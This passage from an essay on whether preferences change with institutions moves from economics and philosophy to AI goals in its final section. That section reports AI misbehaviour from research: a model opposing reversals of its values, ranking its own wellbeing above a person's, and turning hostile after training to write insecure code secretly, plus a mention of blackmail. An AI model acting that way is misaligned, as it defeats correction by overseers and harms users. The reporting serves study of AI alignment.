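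The cases of harm therefore have different causes. The regular blood donors Bowles described already had a reason to give, and money may have made their gift feel less generous. The parents in Haifa had either a scruple or a fear that kept them punctual, and a small fine removed it. Crowding out seems most likely when many people already act from a moral motive and the payment is too small to replace it, but in Sweden even those conditions did not produce it. A council that wants to pay volunteers would do better to test payment on one street first than to rely on either the standard model or the day-care study.

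### Sharing with strangers

In the ultimatum game, the second person in Elizabeth Hoffman's $10 experiment could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001), including Bowles and Gintis, ran this game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating at work. Together these two features explained about two thirds of the variation between societies, while individual differences such as age and wealth explained little.

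Writers who think that markets make people selfish would have expected offers to fall with trade. But neither pattern would show that institutions had changed tastes, because a selfish person may also make generous offers. Suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to divide and thinks her partner would certainly accept $5 but would accept $2 only half the time. Offering $5 leaves her with $5, and offering $2 leaves her with 0.5 × 8 = $4 on average, so she offers $5. If she moves to a place where people accept $2 four times out of five, offering $2 leaves her with $6.40 on average, so she lowers her offer to $2 even though only her belief about other people has changed.

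Carpenter gives an example from Zimbabwe, where resettled villagers, who had much better access to markets, made higher offers than villagers who hadn't resettled. Markets might have made them fairer, but offers in the new settlements also rose when people were less sure what others would accept, which gave even selfish people a reason to offer more. Fear of rejection is a less natural explanation in Lamalera, where the average offer was more than half. The whale hunters there have strict rules for sharing a catch and may have applied them to the game, which wouldn't necessarily mean they cared more about strangers.

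Carpenter designed his own experiment to avoid this problem. He measured how much people cared about others before and after a bargaining game, using choices that the other person could not reject. Before the game, each participant made 24 choices between two ways of allocating money to herself and a stranger. Some people then bargained with the same partner for ten rounds, and others got a new partner each round. Afterwards, each participant made eight decisions about how much money to pass on. A control group of 36 people made only the two sets of choices, so that Carpenter could allow for differences between the two measures.

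Since nobody could reject these allocations, fear of rejection can't explain why people became less generous after anonymous or competitive dealings. The drop is therefore much stronger evidence of a change in taste than lower ultimatum offers would be. But the second measurement came in the same session as the game, so it can't show whether the change lasted beyond it. People may also have learned that others in the room were selfish and decided that they deserved less, which would be a change in beliefs about the recipients rather than in taste.

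An experiment with German children provides evidence of a longer-lasting change. Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned mentors to some primary-school children from poorer families for a year. The mentored children became more prosocial than the others, and the difference was still there two years later. The effect was large enough that such programmes could close the gap in prosociality between poorer and better-off children. The researchers think the mentors worked partly as role models and partly by giving the children more intense contact with another person.

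This study meets two conditions that most of the others don't. Mentors were assigned at random, so the children's existing preferences couldn't have determined who got one, and the difference in prosociality outlasted the mentoring, as Bowles's criterion requires. The main doubt is about the measure of prosociality, which combined sharing in experiments with trust and mothers' reports of their children's behaviour. Trust is partly a belief about other people, and a year with a kind student gives a child good reason to expect more kindness, even if the child's preferences haven't changed. Changed beliefs don't as easily explain sharing with a stranger who can't return the favour.

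Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) ran a field experiment on whether preferences are stable, and borrowed the title of Stigler and Becker's paper for their own. They used a randomised programme that changed people's opportunities, and measured the same people's attitudes to risk, willingness to compete and confidence over time. At any one time, people differed considerably on these measures. Attitudes to risk and competition were consistent with preferences that depend on current circumstances, whereas confidence seemed to depend on past experience.

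Stigler and Becker could accept much of this. They would say people with different opportunities face different shadow prices, so they will take different risks even if they have the same tastes. Their claim that tastes are alike in everyone covers only basic aims, which the experiment didn't measure, so the large differences between people don't contradict it. Confidence is also a doubtful example of a preference. Someone who has won several competitions has evidence that she is good at them, so if her confidence grows, she may just have learned something about herself.

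### Which findings show changed tastes

An economist who wants only to forecast lateness in Haifa may not care whether parents stopped feeling guilty about being late or stopped fearing the consequences, since a forecast based on the usual effect of fines would have been wrong either way. The difference matters more to someone who wants to reverse the effect or know what people would choose if they were better informed. The findings fall into three groups on this question, although several are borderline.

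| Finding | Taste or belief? | Evidence that would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children with mentors became more prosocial | Changed tastes, at least in part | Anonymous sharing tasks, reported separately from trust |
| People gave less after anonymous or competitive games | Changed tastes, perhaps briefly | The same choices a month later |
| Italian bank clients disliked an even gamble more after 2008 | Probably changed tastes | Results for clients whose wealth and jobs were safe |
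| Bulgarians who had lost money expected another banking crisis | Changed beliefs | Little more needed |
| Americans with low lifetime returns bought fewer shares | Changed beliefs, at least in part | Their response to bets with known odds |
| Confidence depended on past experience | Possibly changed beliefs | Whether accurate feedback removes the difference |
| Hesitant Americans responded badly to payments | Possibly changed beliefs | Their views of the vaccine's safety after the offer |
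| East Germans favoured the state | Cannot tell | Their choices in dividing money between rich and poor strangers, with no government involved |
| Parents came late after a fine | Cannot tell | Their punctuality at a new day-care centre |
| Ultimatum offers rose with trade | Cannot tell | Sharing that the other person can't reject |
| Laboratory investors were cautious after a crash | Cannot tell | More precise measures, and a reward for starting afresh |

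The best evidence of changed tastes comes from small experiments and a mentoring programme. The changes that affected millions of people are the hardest to interpret, partly because nobody can assign a political regime at random. But researchers could have cheaply collected some of the missing evidence by asking East and West Germans to divide €100 between two strangers, one rich and one poor. If East Germans had given more to the poor stranger, greater trust in the state could not have been the reason.

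## Judging policies that change the preferences used to judge them

Economists usually call a policy an improvement if it gives people more of what they prefer. This test works when people rank the options the same way before and after the policy, but it may not give a single answer when the policy changes their ranking. Suppose researchers proved that communism had given East Germans a stronger taste for equality. Anyone judging whether reunification was good for East Germans would still have to choose between using their preferences in 1989 and using their later ones.

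### One street and two rankings

A town council is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. All the town's residents drive there now and want it to stay open. If the council closes it, the residents will get used to walking and to café tables, and after a few years they will all prefer it closed.

| | Open street | Closed street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking A, which residents hold while the street is open | 6 | 4 |
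| Ranking B, which they hold some years after it closes | 3 | 7 |

Ranking A favours leaving the street open and ranking B favours closing it. Whatever the council does, the residents will end up thinking it chose correctly, so telling the council to satisfy their preferences doesn't determine what it should do. Arrow's problem of combining different people's rankings doesn't arise here, because the residents all agree at any given time.

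The opposite pattern is also possible. Jon Elster describes someone who would rather live in London when he is in Paris, and in Paris when he is in London. If the residents were like that, they would regret whatever the council did.

Residents get 6 from an open street under ranking A and 7 from a closed one under ranking B. The higher number is a reason to close the street only if both are on a common scale of satisfaction, like the one that let Elena compare life as an ambitious lawyer with life as a contented teacher. Even with such a scale, the council could raise the score by making residents easier to please. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* suggests that one can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference so that the two match.

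A change in preferences makes a policy harder to judge only if the old and new preferences disagree about it. If residents prefer an open street now and would still prefer one after years of living with a closed one, closing it would be a mistake by either set of preferences.

### Wants that production creates

*The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958), disputes economists' case for ever more production in rich countries, which was that production meets people's wants. Galbraith argued that wants can be urgent only if they originate with the person who has them, as hunger does. He thought that production in a rich society creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively because people want what their neighbours have, and actively through advertising.

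Galbraith thought even silly wants could be worth satisfying. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts one morning and chamber pots the next, it would make sense to find him those goods. But if he had raised the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy his passion only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith concluded that economists can't assume a society is better off because it produces more.

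Suppose a family wants ten things and can afford eight of them. Some years later it can afford thirteen, but its neighbours and advertisers have taught it to want fifteen. The family is no better off if we count unmet wants, since it still lacks two things, but it has gained five if we count satisfied wants. Galbraith's argument works best if we count unmet wants, because he sees production as filling a gap that production itself has created.

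Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and that they learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody felt a need for literature before anyone had written any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope didn't originate with him. When schools succeed in giving children a taste for poetry, few people think the poetry is therefore worthless.

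Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing wants and determining them. A shopper sees the advertisements of many competing firms, as well as what her neighbours buy, so no single firm can decide what she will want. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some force if a producer could determine what people want. He also thought Galbraith was offering the state an excuse to force people to spend their incomes on purposes Galbraith approved of.

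One of Galbraith's comparisons supports part of Hayek's reply. Galbraith likens economists to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is filling them by knocking people over with his car. The doctor created the injured pedestrians' need for beds, but they still need them urgently, so a want can be urgent without originating with the person who has it. But nobody would thank the doctor for the good the beds do, and Galbraith is right that a producer can't prove its worth just by meeting a need it created.

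The pedestrians are an easy case because they would rather not be hit, and being hit doesn't change that preference. Novels are a harder case because someone who learns to love them is glad she did, but so is someone who learns to love a pointless phone game. Hayek would therefore need a reason other than these acquired preferences to call the novels more valuable. Stigler and Becker avoid the difficulty by treating advertisements as information about how to satisfy unchanging tastes.

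### The fox's argument

Elster's fox raises the same problem without any advertiser. In an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Elster addresses utilitarians who judge an allocation by how well it satisfies people's wants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The best allocation is the one that best satisfies people's wants.
2. The fox doesn't want the grapes, because he thinks they are sour.
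3. Keeping the grapes from him therefore costs him nothing.
4. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them.
5. If his exclusion caused his lack of interest, his lack of interest can't justify the exclusion.

Elster accepts the last step, so he rejects the first. He calls preferences like the fox's adaptive because they have adjusted to what is available. His argument shows that whoever fenced off the grapes can't defend the fence by pointing out that the fox doesn't want them. But the fox may now be perfectly happy without grapes, so the argument doesn't establish that he would be better off with them.

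In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton calls the fable a slightly inaccurate illustration because the fox has a false belief and hasn't simply stopped wanting grapes. He adds that if people's desires could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so the utilitarian's rule would give no guidance.

Elster has to separate adaptation from learning, because it would be strange to dismiss a preference just because experience had produced it. He discusses Amartya Sen's example of a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city for better pay, but whose tastes may change once he is there. If the worker has learned what city life is like, he should still prefer it after moving back to the farm, but if he has only got used to it, his old preference will return. Elster admits the test isn't perfect, since some addictions are also irreversible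 and people can lose a preference they acquired by learning.

Elster also wants to allow for people who deliberately change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do, which he calls character planning. A man in a disappointing marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he might try to appreciate his wife's good points. Elster thinks that running down what one can't have is typical of adaptation, which happens without the person's awareness and tends to go further than it needs to. Planners usually try to see more good in what they can have.

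Elster also tentatively proposes a test for adaptive preferences. A change in what is available may make someone indifferent between two options she used to rank, but it shouldn't reverse her ranking. When the fox gives up on grapes, he shouldn't also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. But a reversal isn't enough to prove adaptation. A farm worker who spends time in the city might reverse his ranking of ploughs and tractors because he learned something about machines.

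Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy but finds Elster's account of how it differs from planning unclear. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but planning has causes too. He calls it unconscious, but people don't usually decide to want food or sleep either, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy. He also says that drives produce adaptive preferences, while planners act on preferences about their own preferences. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her that she should have only obedient desires. If this leads her to suppress her dislike of washing the dishes, she seems less autonomous, even though she is acting on a preference about her own preferences.

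Colburn proposes instead that a preference is adaptive when its explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has it. This seems to fit the fox. If he says openly that he has given up grapes because he can't reach them, he is planning. But he can hardly go on believing that they are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), disagrees with Elster more deeply and denies that autonomy fundamentally conflicts with adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve.

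Elster's largest example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that it gave people more ambitious wants as well as more goods. With invented figures, his case looks like this:

| | Village life | Factory town | Richer factory town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences people have in the village | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Preferences people have in the factory town | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The villagers want to stay where they are, while the townspeople want to go further and would hate to go back. If everyone's satisfaction is measured on the same scale, moving to the factory town lowers it from 10 to 7, so a utilitarian has to oppose the move. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks people who stop adapting to a narrow life gain autonomy, which can be worth some frustration. If only satisfaction mattered, a government could solve its social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

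The tranquilliser example is a strong objection to counting only satisfaction. But Elster admits he can't define an autonomous want, so he can't say how much frustration it is worth. He also thinks the pursuit of goods eventually turns from a liberation into something like an addiction, a view close to Galbraith's.

### Villagers who didn't complain

In the introduction to their book, Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. A severely oppressed person may lack the courage to want freedom, or may have had too little experience of it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum develops this idea in *Women and Human Development* with examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, did heavier work than the men for less pay and never protested. Near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to severely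 malnourished women in a village with no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it as unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum rejects the view that every existing preference should count equally, because it would mean leaving Jayamma's pay unchanged on the grounds that she accepts it. She also rejects the view that people's desires are irrelevant once a philosopher has worked out what is good for them. She proposes that governments guarantee certain central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence.

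Critics ask what entitles feminists to tell other women what to want. Nussbaum answers that she aims to give people capabilities, not to force people to use them. A woman who can get enough food is still free to fast. She adds that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire even for basic liberties, so a government that never questioned existing wants might serve democracy badly. She also gives weight to the unwillingness of the women in Andhra Pradesh to go back to their old lives. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because successfully indoctrinated people wouldn't choose to go back either.

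Nussbaum's examples are less paternalistic than her critics fear, however, because they don't clearly involve preferences for bad conditions. Vasanti thought abuse was painful and bad but that women had to put up with it, and Nussbaum herself hesitates to call this a preference. Jayamma thought nothing could be changed. An offer of equal pay would show whether she had stopped wanting more money or had only given up hope of getting it, just as offering Maya a free umbrella showed why she had stopped buying them. The village women lacked information about their health. Giving people information or new options doesn't override what they want.

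The objection has more force when people understand their options and still choose differently. Nussbaum's approach lets a woman refuse to visit a clinic, but someone has to pay for the clinic. If well-informed villagers would rather spend the money on a temple, a government that builds the clinic anyway has overruled them, even if nobody has to use it.

### The far-sighted heroin user

Stigler and Becker are much less willing to question what people want, so they conclude that stopping a far-sighted heroin user would make him worse off. Suppose heroin gives him 10 units of utility this year and lowers his utility by 3 units in each of the next three years. He gains 10 − 9 = 1 unit overall, which he would lose if the government stopped him. A treatment that halved the later harm would instead leave him 4.5 units better off, and Stigler and Becker suggest methadone as a possible example.

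Their conclusion follows almost directly from their assumptions. The user has the same tastes throughout his life, forecasts accurately and sticks to his plan, so he wouldn't take heroin unless it left him better off. If he instead expects to lose 3 units a year but loses 4, he ends up 2 units worse off, and prevention would have helped him.

The claim also depends on his tastes staying the same. Suppose heroin makes him neglect his children and stop minding that he does. He ranks that life very low before he starts, but is content once he is living it. As with the council's street, the judgment depends on whether we use his preferences from before or after the change, and an accurate forecast doesn't settle which to use. The calculation also leaves out any loss to the children.

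### Why strangers have an interest in what people want

Bowles argues that the public has an interest in how people acquire preferences that affect others in ways no contract covers. Strangers benefit from a person's generosity, or from her willingness to stand up to bullies, without paying her for it, and people near a smoker suffer from his taste for cigarettes without compensation.

Suppose a delivery company sets its drivers against one another. This saves £400 a year per driver, of which the company gives the driver £100, so both gain and agree to it. But the drivers get used to rivalry and become less helpful at home too, which costs their neighbours £700 a year per driver. Overall, people are £300 a year worse off for each driver. Bowles calls this the cultural equivalent of a market failure. It resembles pollution, except that the harm comes through a change in what the drivers want.

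The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a market can't raise any moral question in itself, because nobody in it is compelled. Bowles replies that people already accept a public interest in schooling, partly because everyone has to live with how children turn out. The same reasoning applies to jobs and markets if they also shape people. He sees no reason to expect a society to drift towards the norms that serve it best, citing blood feuds, which have lasted a long time in some places despite the harm they do.

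His argument implies that reformers who try to improve markets by making contracts more complete may leave people worse off, if the new contracts weaken the trust that people still need wherever contracts have gaps.

It is harder to say whether markets make people better or worse. In *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?*, Bowles (2011) reports experiments in which incentives weakened ethical motives. But he also reports that people in liberal societies such as Switzerland and Denmark show more generosity, fairness and civic involvement than people in non-liberal ones. He suggests that the rule of law and social mobility may more than offset any damage from market incentives. So even if the public has an interest in how markets shape people, it doesn't follow that the public should want less reliance on markets.

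The argument also doesn't settle whose preferences should count. The £700 figure measures the neighbours' loss by their current preferences, but if they became as competitive as the drivers, they might stop minding. Bowles's case is stronger for harms that people would object to under either set of preferences, such as lung disease. He accepts that economists who adopted his idea would have to confront the long-standing liberal reluctance to rank some ends above others. That reluctance is useful here, because religion and friendship also affect how people treat strangers, and few people would want the government to manage either.

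### What to go by instead

If the council goes by what residents want now, it will leave the street open to cars. This respects the people who would have to live through the change. But they like driving there partly because an earlier council built the street for cars, so following their current preferences gives past policies too much influence over future ones. Similarly, nobody in the Andhra Pradesh villages was asking for clean water, but that would have been a poor reason to leave them without it.

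Going by what residents will want later doesn't help the council choose, because each policy will produce people who like it. That standard would also justify any government, advertiser or AI system that could make people content with whatever they got. Elster considers whether the farm worker's later liking for the city could justify moving him there. He thinks that if people reversibly come to prefer wherever they happen to be, justifying the move this way amounts to ignoring preferences altogether.

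Asking people who have tried both options is better. It corrects mistakes like the fox's belief about the grapes, and Elster thinks utilitarians could accept it as an extension of their theory. They could even run systematic experiments to let people sample different ways of life. But he warns that although people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would choose better between country and city, they would have less character of their own. And if residents always favour the kind of street they have had most recently, trying both won't give them a settled ranking.

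The council could instead compare what each policy lets people do, regardless of what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant only the satisfaction of desires, a ruler could make people freer by conditioning them to desire less. Elster prefers to measure freedom by counting the things a person wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do, giving more weight to the important ones. Opportunities are easy to compare when one policy offers everything the other does and more. But closing the street takes away a route for drivers and adds a place for children to play. Someone has to decide which matters more, and if the council asks the residents, it faces the same two rankings again.

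Nussbaum would decide what matters most by argument, at least for the capabilities on her list. Her approach gives a clear answer about clean water or domestic violence, whichever ranking people hold. It offers little guidance on café tables, but she designed the list for basic political principles, not for every local decision. Adaptation can still affect its judgments because, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out, the capability approach sometimes amounts to judging people's wellbeing by whether they fulfil their desires, which may have adapted.

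The council can at least run a trial with a street, closing it to cars for two years, reopening it for two years and then asking residents what they want. If most still want it closed after it has reopened, they have probably learned something about living without traffic. If they have gone back to wanting cars, the council would do better to decide by the number of accidents, which residents dislike whether or not they want cars on the street.

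## What the debate suggests about treating an AI's goals as an independent input

Someone who models an artificial agent can specify what it wants, whereas a council has to work with the wants its residents already have. Researchers often use the economist's formula, in which one part of the agent, usually called a world model, predicts the results of each action and a separate utility function scores them. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes how AI researchers took this approach from expected utility theory. He quotes Parkes and Wellman, who said the field aims to build "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Naudé thinks the theory may fit machines better than people, because people often break its rules.

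Suppose a program decides whether to water the tomatoes in a greenhouse. Its world model gives them a 90% chance of surviving if it waters them and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

| Goal | Utility if they survive | Utility if they die | Watering | Not watering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grow tomatoes | 10 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Kill tomatoes | 0 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

A designer can swap one goal for the other without changing the forecast, and a more accurate forecast would help the program achieve either goal. The goals are exogenous in the same sense as Maya's preference for staying dry.

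Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws an agent's utility function at random to represent complete ignorance of its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. The draw can't favour any outcome, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes must give an equally likely utility function. It also can't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.

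Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to outcome A, and the other leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, two thirds of randomly drawn agents take the second door, though none of them values having a choice for its own sake. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as resources or staying in operation, are useful for most final goals.

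But the figure of two thirds depends on how the agents' goals are drawn. If training made A the favourite of 80% of agents, only 20% would take the second door. Similarly, the results of the two-occupation model depended on whether wages could shift the spread of workers' tastes. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but that it may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

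### Any intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known defence of separating goals from abilities. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent AI could therefore have only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

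The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how goals arise. It could still be true even if every AI system ever built turned out to be kind. Bostrom also points out that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a system a particular goal would be easy.

The thesis rules out the reassuring argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is good and therefore want it. David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire would also rule this out, but Bostrom's position doesn't depend on Hume's. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a system might have a desire strong enough to override them.

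Bostrom also doesn't need to claim that every goal is reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no side on whether this man is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Economists are similarly permissive when they ask only that a person's tastes be consistent.

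Binmore's Aesop's Principle also separates goals from beliefs, but within a single agent, whereas Bostrom compares possible agents. A system that came to care about whales because of what it read about them would violate Binmore's principle but would still be one of Bostrom's possible agents.

The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have a bad goal. Tarsney says the argument for catastrophe also requires that it be hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed its unwanted tendencies. It further requires that a system with superhuman abilities that sought power would be a catastrophic danger to people. He isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, partly because it is unclear how hard the training problem will be.

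### Values that come with knowledge

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reject the economist's utility function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* treats a person as something like a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. On this theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" If she thinks of herself as a person who likes rock music, she has constructed that thought from her memories and the norms of her social groups rather than looked it up in a utility function.

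A goal can enter this theory as part of the context. If someone tells a system trained on business writing that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, it will continue with the kind of actions such writing recommends. It then acts like a profit maximiser without a built-in utility function for profit. The DeepMind team argues that this makes the theory simpler than rational choice theory, which needs both a maximisation process and a utility function that the modeller supplies.

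Someone who uses the theory doesn't have to write down a utility function, but still has to supply the training text, memories and identity from which preferences emerge. The team also says the theory can reproduce everything that rewards and utilities explain, and more. Critics disliked the same kind of freedom in Becker's hidden stocks of capital. The theory is more useful as a suggestion about where preferences come from, which is consistent with the view of Bowles, whom the team cites.

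The 2026 theory is mainly about people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version, applies the same idea to machines. It discusses a cleaning robot, described by AI safety researchers in 2016, that should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone because the phone probably belongs to someone. Researchers expected to have to write a reward function for such a robot, and it is very hard to write one that covers everything common sense does. A language model already has the information that phones are more likely than wrappers to have owners, so one can just tell it to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues think such systems are more likely to fail by forgetting which role they are meant to play.

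In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He says decision theory assumes that knowledge and values are independent, which is mathematically convenient but unrealistic. In animals the two evolved together. An animal's dislike of a bitter berry, for example, is also a prediction that eating it could be harmful.

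Heylighen thinks language models absorb values along with knowledge because most writers express views that their readers find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it. If someone asks for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model won't propose turning people into paperclips, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

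Heylighen also argues more generally that any intelligence that has to deal with the real world needs values to identify what is relevant, because no computer could score every option against a utility function. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Heylighen thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would be overwhelmed by its own list of possible obstacles, which would include hurricanes, termites and nesting birds.

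This second argument shows that agents need shortcuts, but a shortcut can serve a bad goal as well as a good one. Chess programs beat the best human players by pursuing the single goal of winning, without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. Good swindlers also notice very quickly what is relevant to their goal, and they operate in the open world, so the point holds even though Heylighen could object that chess is a closed world with simple rules.

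The first argument is stronger, although it doesn't contradict Bostrom. It is about how one kind of system gets its values, which Bostrom's thesis leaves open. Heylighen also seems overconfident about what models will absorb. People write novels about murderers and manuals for burglars, and a model can learn to continue those. He himself says that developers need to add guardrails, for example to stop a model from blackmailing a boss to save its user's job. Developers wouldn't need guardrails if what models learn from text made unethical steps practically impossible.

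### Why would the goal stay fixed?

The blogger nostalgebraist had asked a narrower question in June 2022, in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with abilities as general as a person's. Writers on AI risk often picture an AGI as a set of abilities inside a wrapper. The wrapper contains a single final goal and determines when the system uses each ability. Nothing inside the wrapper can change the goal.

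nostalgebraist pointed out that the abilities do all the work in this picture, since wanting paperclips doesn't tell anyone how to win at chess. People became far more capable than other apes without having such a wrapper. They plan across many parts of their lives, but their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. An AI like that might be unsure about morality, and people might be able to talk it out of a bad plan. For nostalgebraist, the important question is whether an AI's preferences must stay fixed, and it makes no difference whether they must also be consistent.

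In one of the main replies to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, Rob Bensinger argued that goals can start out unstable and become stable later. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then has very different goals. If human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, because otherwise each will keep undoing what the other does.

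Bostrom had already argued that agents have a reason to guard their final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. He noted some exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, change its goals because it already wanted to become more compassionate, or drop part of a goal that took up too much storage for how rarely it was used.

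These arguments depend on how an agent judges its own future. Elena, the ambitious lawyer in Bernheim and colleagues' theory, judged a new worldview partly by how satisfied she would be once she held it. Bostrom's agent judges the future entirely by its present goals, which is equivalent to a λ of 1. With that λ, Elena would value converting to the simple life at 10 − 8 = 2 and staying ambitious at 8, so she would resist any attempt to change her, whereas the more flexible Elena converted willingly. Bostrom doesn't make this comparison, but it suggests that an agent's λ matters as much as its intelligence, and training might affect both.

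Bensinger's reply also assumes that the agent can control its later selves. Elena can't do this, and most people can do it only a little. A system that could rewrite its own code might be much better at it.

### What trained models choose

A language model's developers don't write down a utility function for it, so researchers have to test whether training has produced anything like one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and the model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options.

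They then looked for the utilities that best fitted each model's answers. Every outcome x got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one outcome averages one unit more than another, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The more coherent a model's preferences are, the better such a formula can predict its choices.

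| Question | Test | Result as models became more capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are preferences transitive? | Search for cycles among sets of three outcomes | Cycles became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models |
| Do models follow expected utility theory? | Compare the utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes | The difference shrank |
| Do models value means to an end? | 20 scenarios in which a starting state makes a good ending more or less likely | The utilities of starting states increasingly reflected where they led |
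| Do models choose what they rank highest? | Open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire | They did so more often, and over 60% of the time for the largest models |
| Do models accept changes to their values? | Ask about futures in which their preferences are reversed | They became more opposed to large reversals |

If a model chose at random between each pair of options, a quarter of its sets of three options would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. A cycle rate below 1% is therefore strong evidence that the model ranks the options consistently, and it is hard to explain if models just repeat unconnected opinions from their training text.

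The models' consistent rankings are also hard to reconcile with Heylighen's 2026 claim that the many values in a model's training text can't be reduced to a single utility function. But most of these tests used only one context, a bare question with two options. Ariely's students also ranked goods consistently, even though a random number influenced their bids. A model could likewise answer a questionnaire consistently but be guided by something else when it writes code or comforts a user. The open-ended questions are better evidence that the ranking guides other behaviour, though even the largest models often chose something other than their top-ranked option.

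Some of the values that emerged were bad. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one country's people more than another's. More encouragingly, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

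The exchange rates between lives may exaggerate the bias. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b.

If two countries have the same a but different values of b, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. If a is 0.1 and the difference is 0.23, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But if the denominator in the earlier formula is 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when equal numbers of lives were at stake. A slight bias would have produced a ten-to-one exchange rate because the model hardly responded to the number of lives. That weak response would also be a serious fault, but it isn't the same as valuing an American at a tenth of a Japanese person. We would need GPT-4o's values of a to know how much of its exchange rate this explains.

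Training on a narrow task can also change values that seem unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

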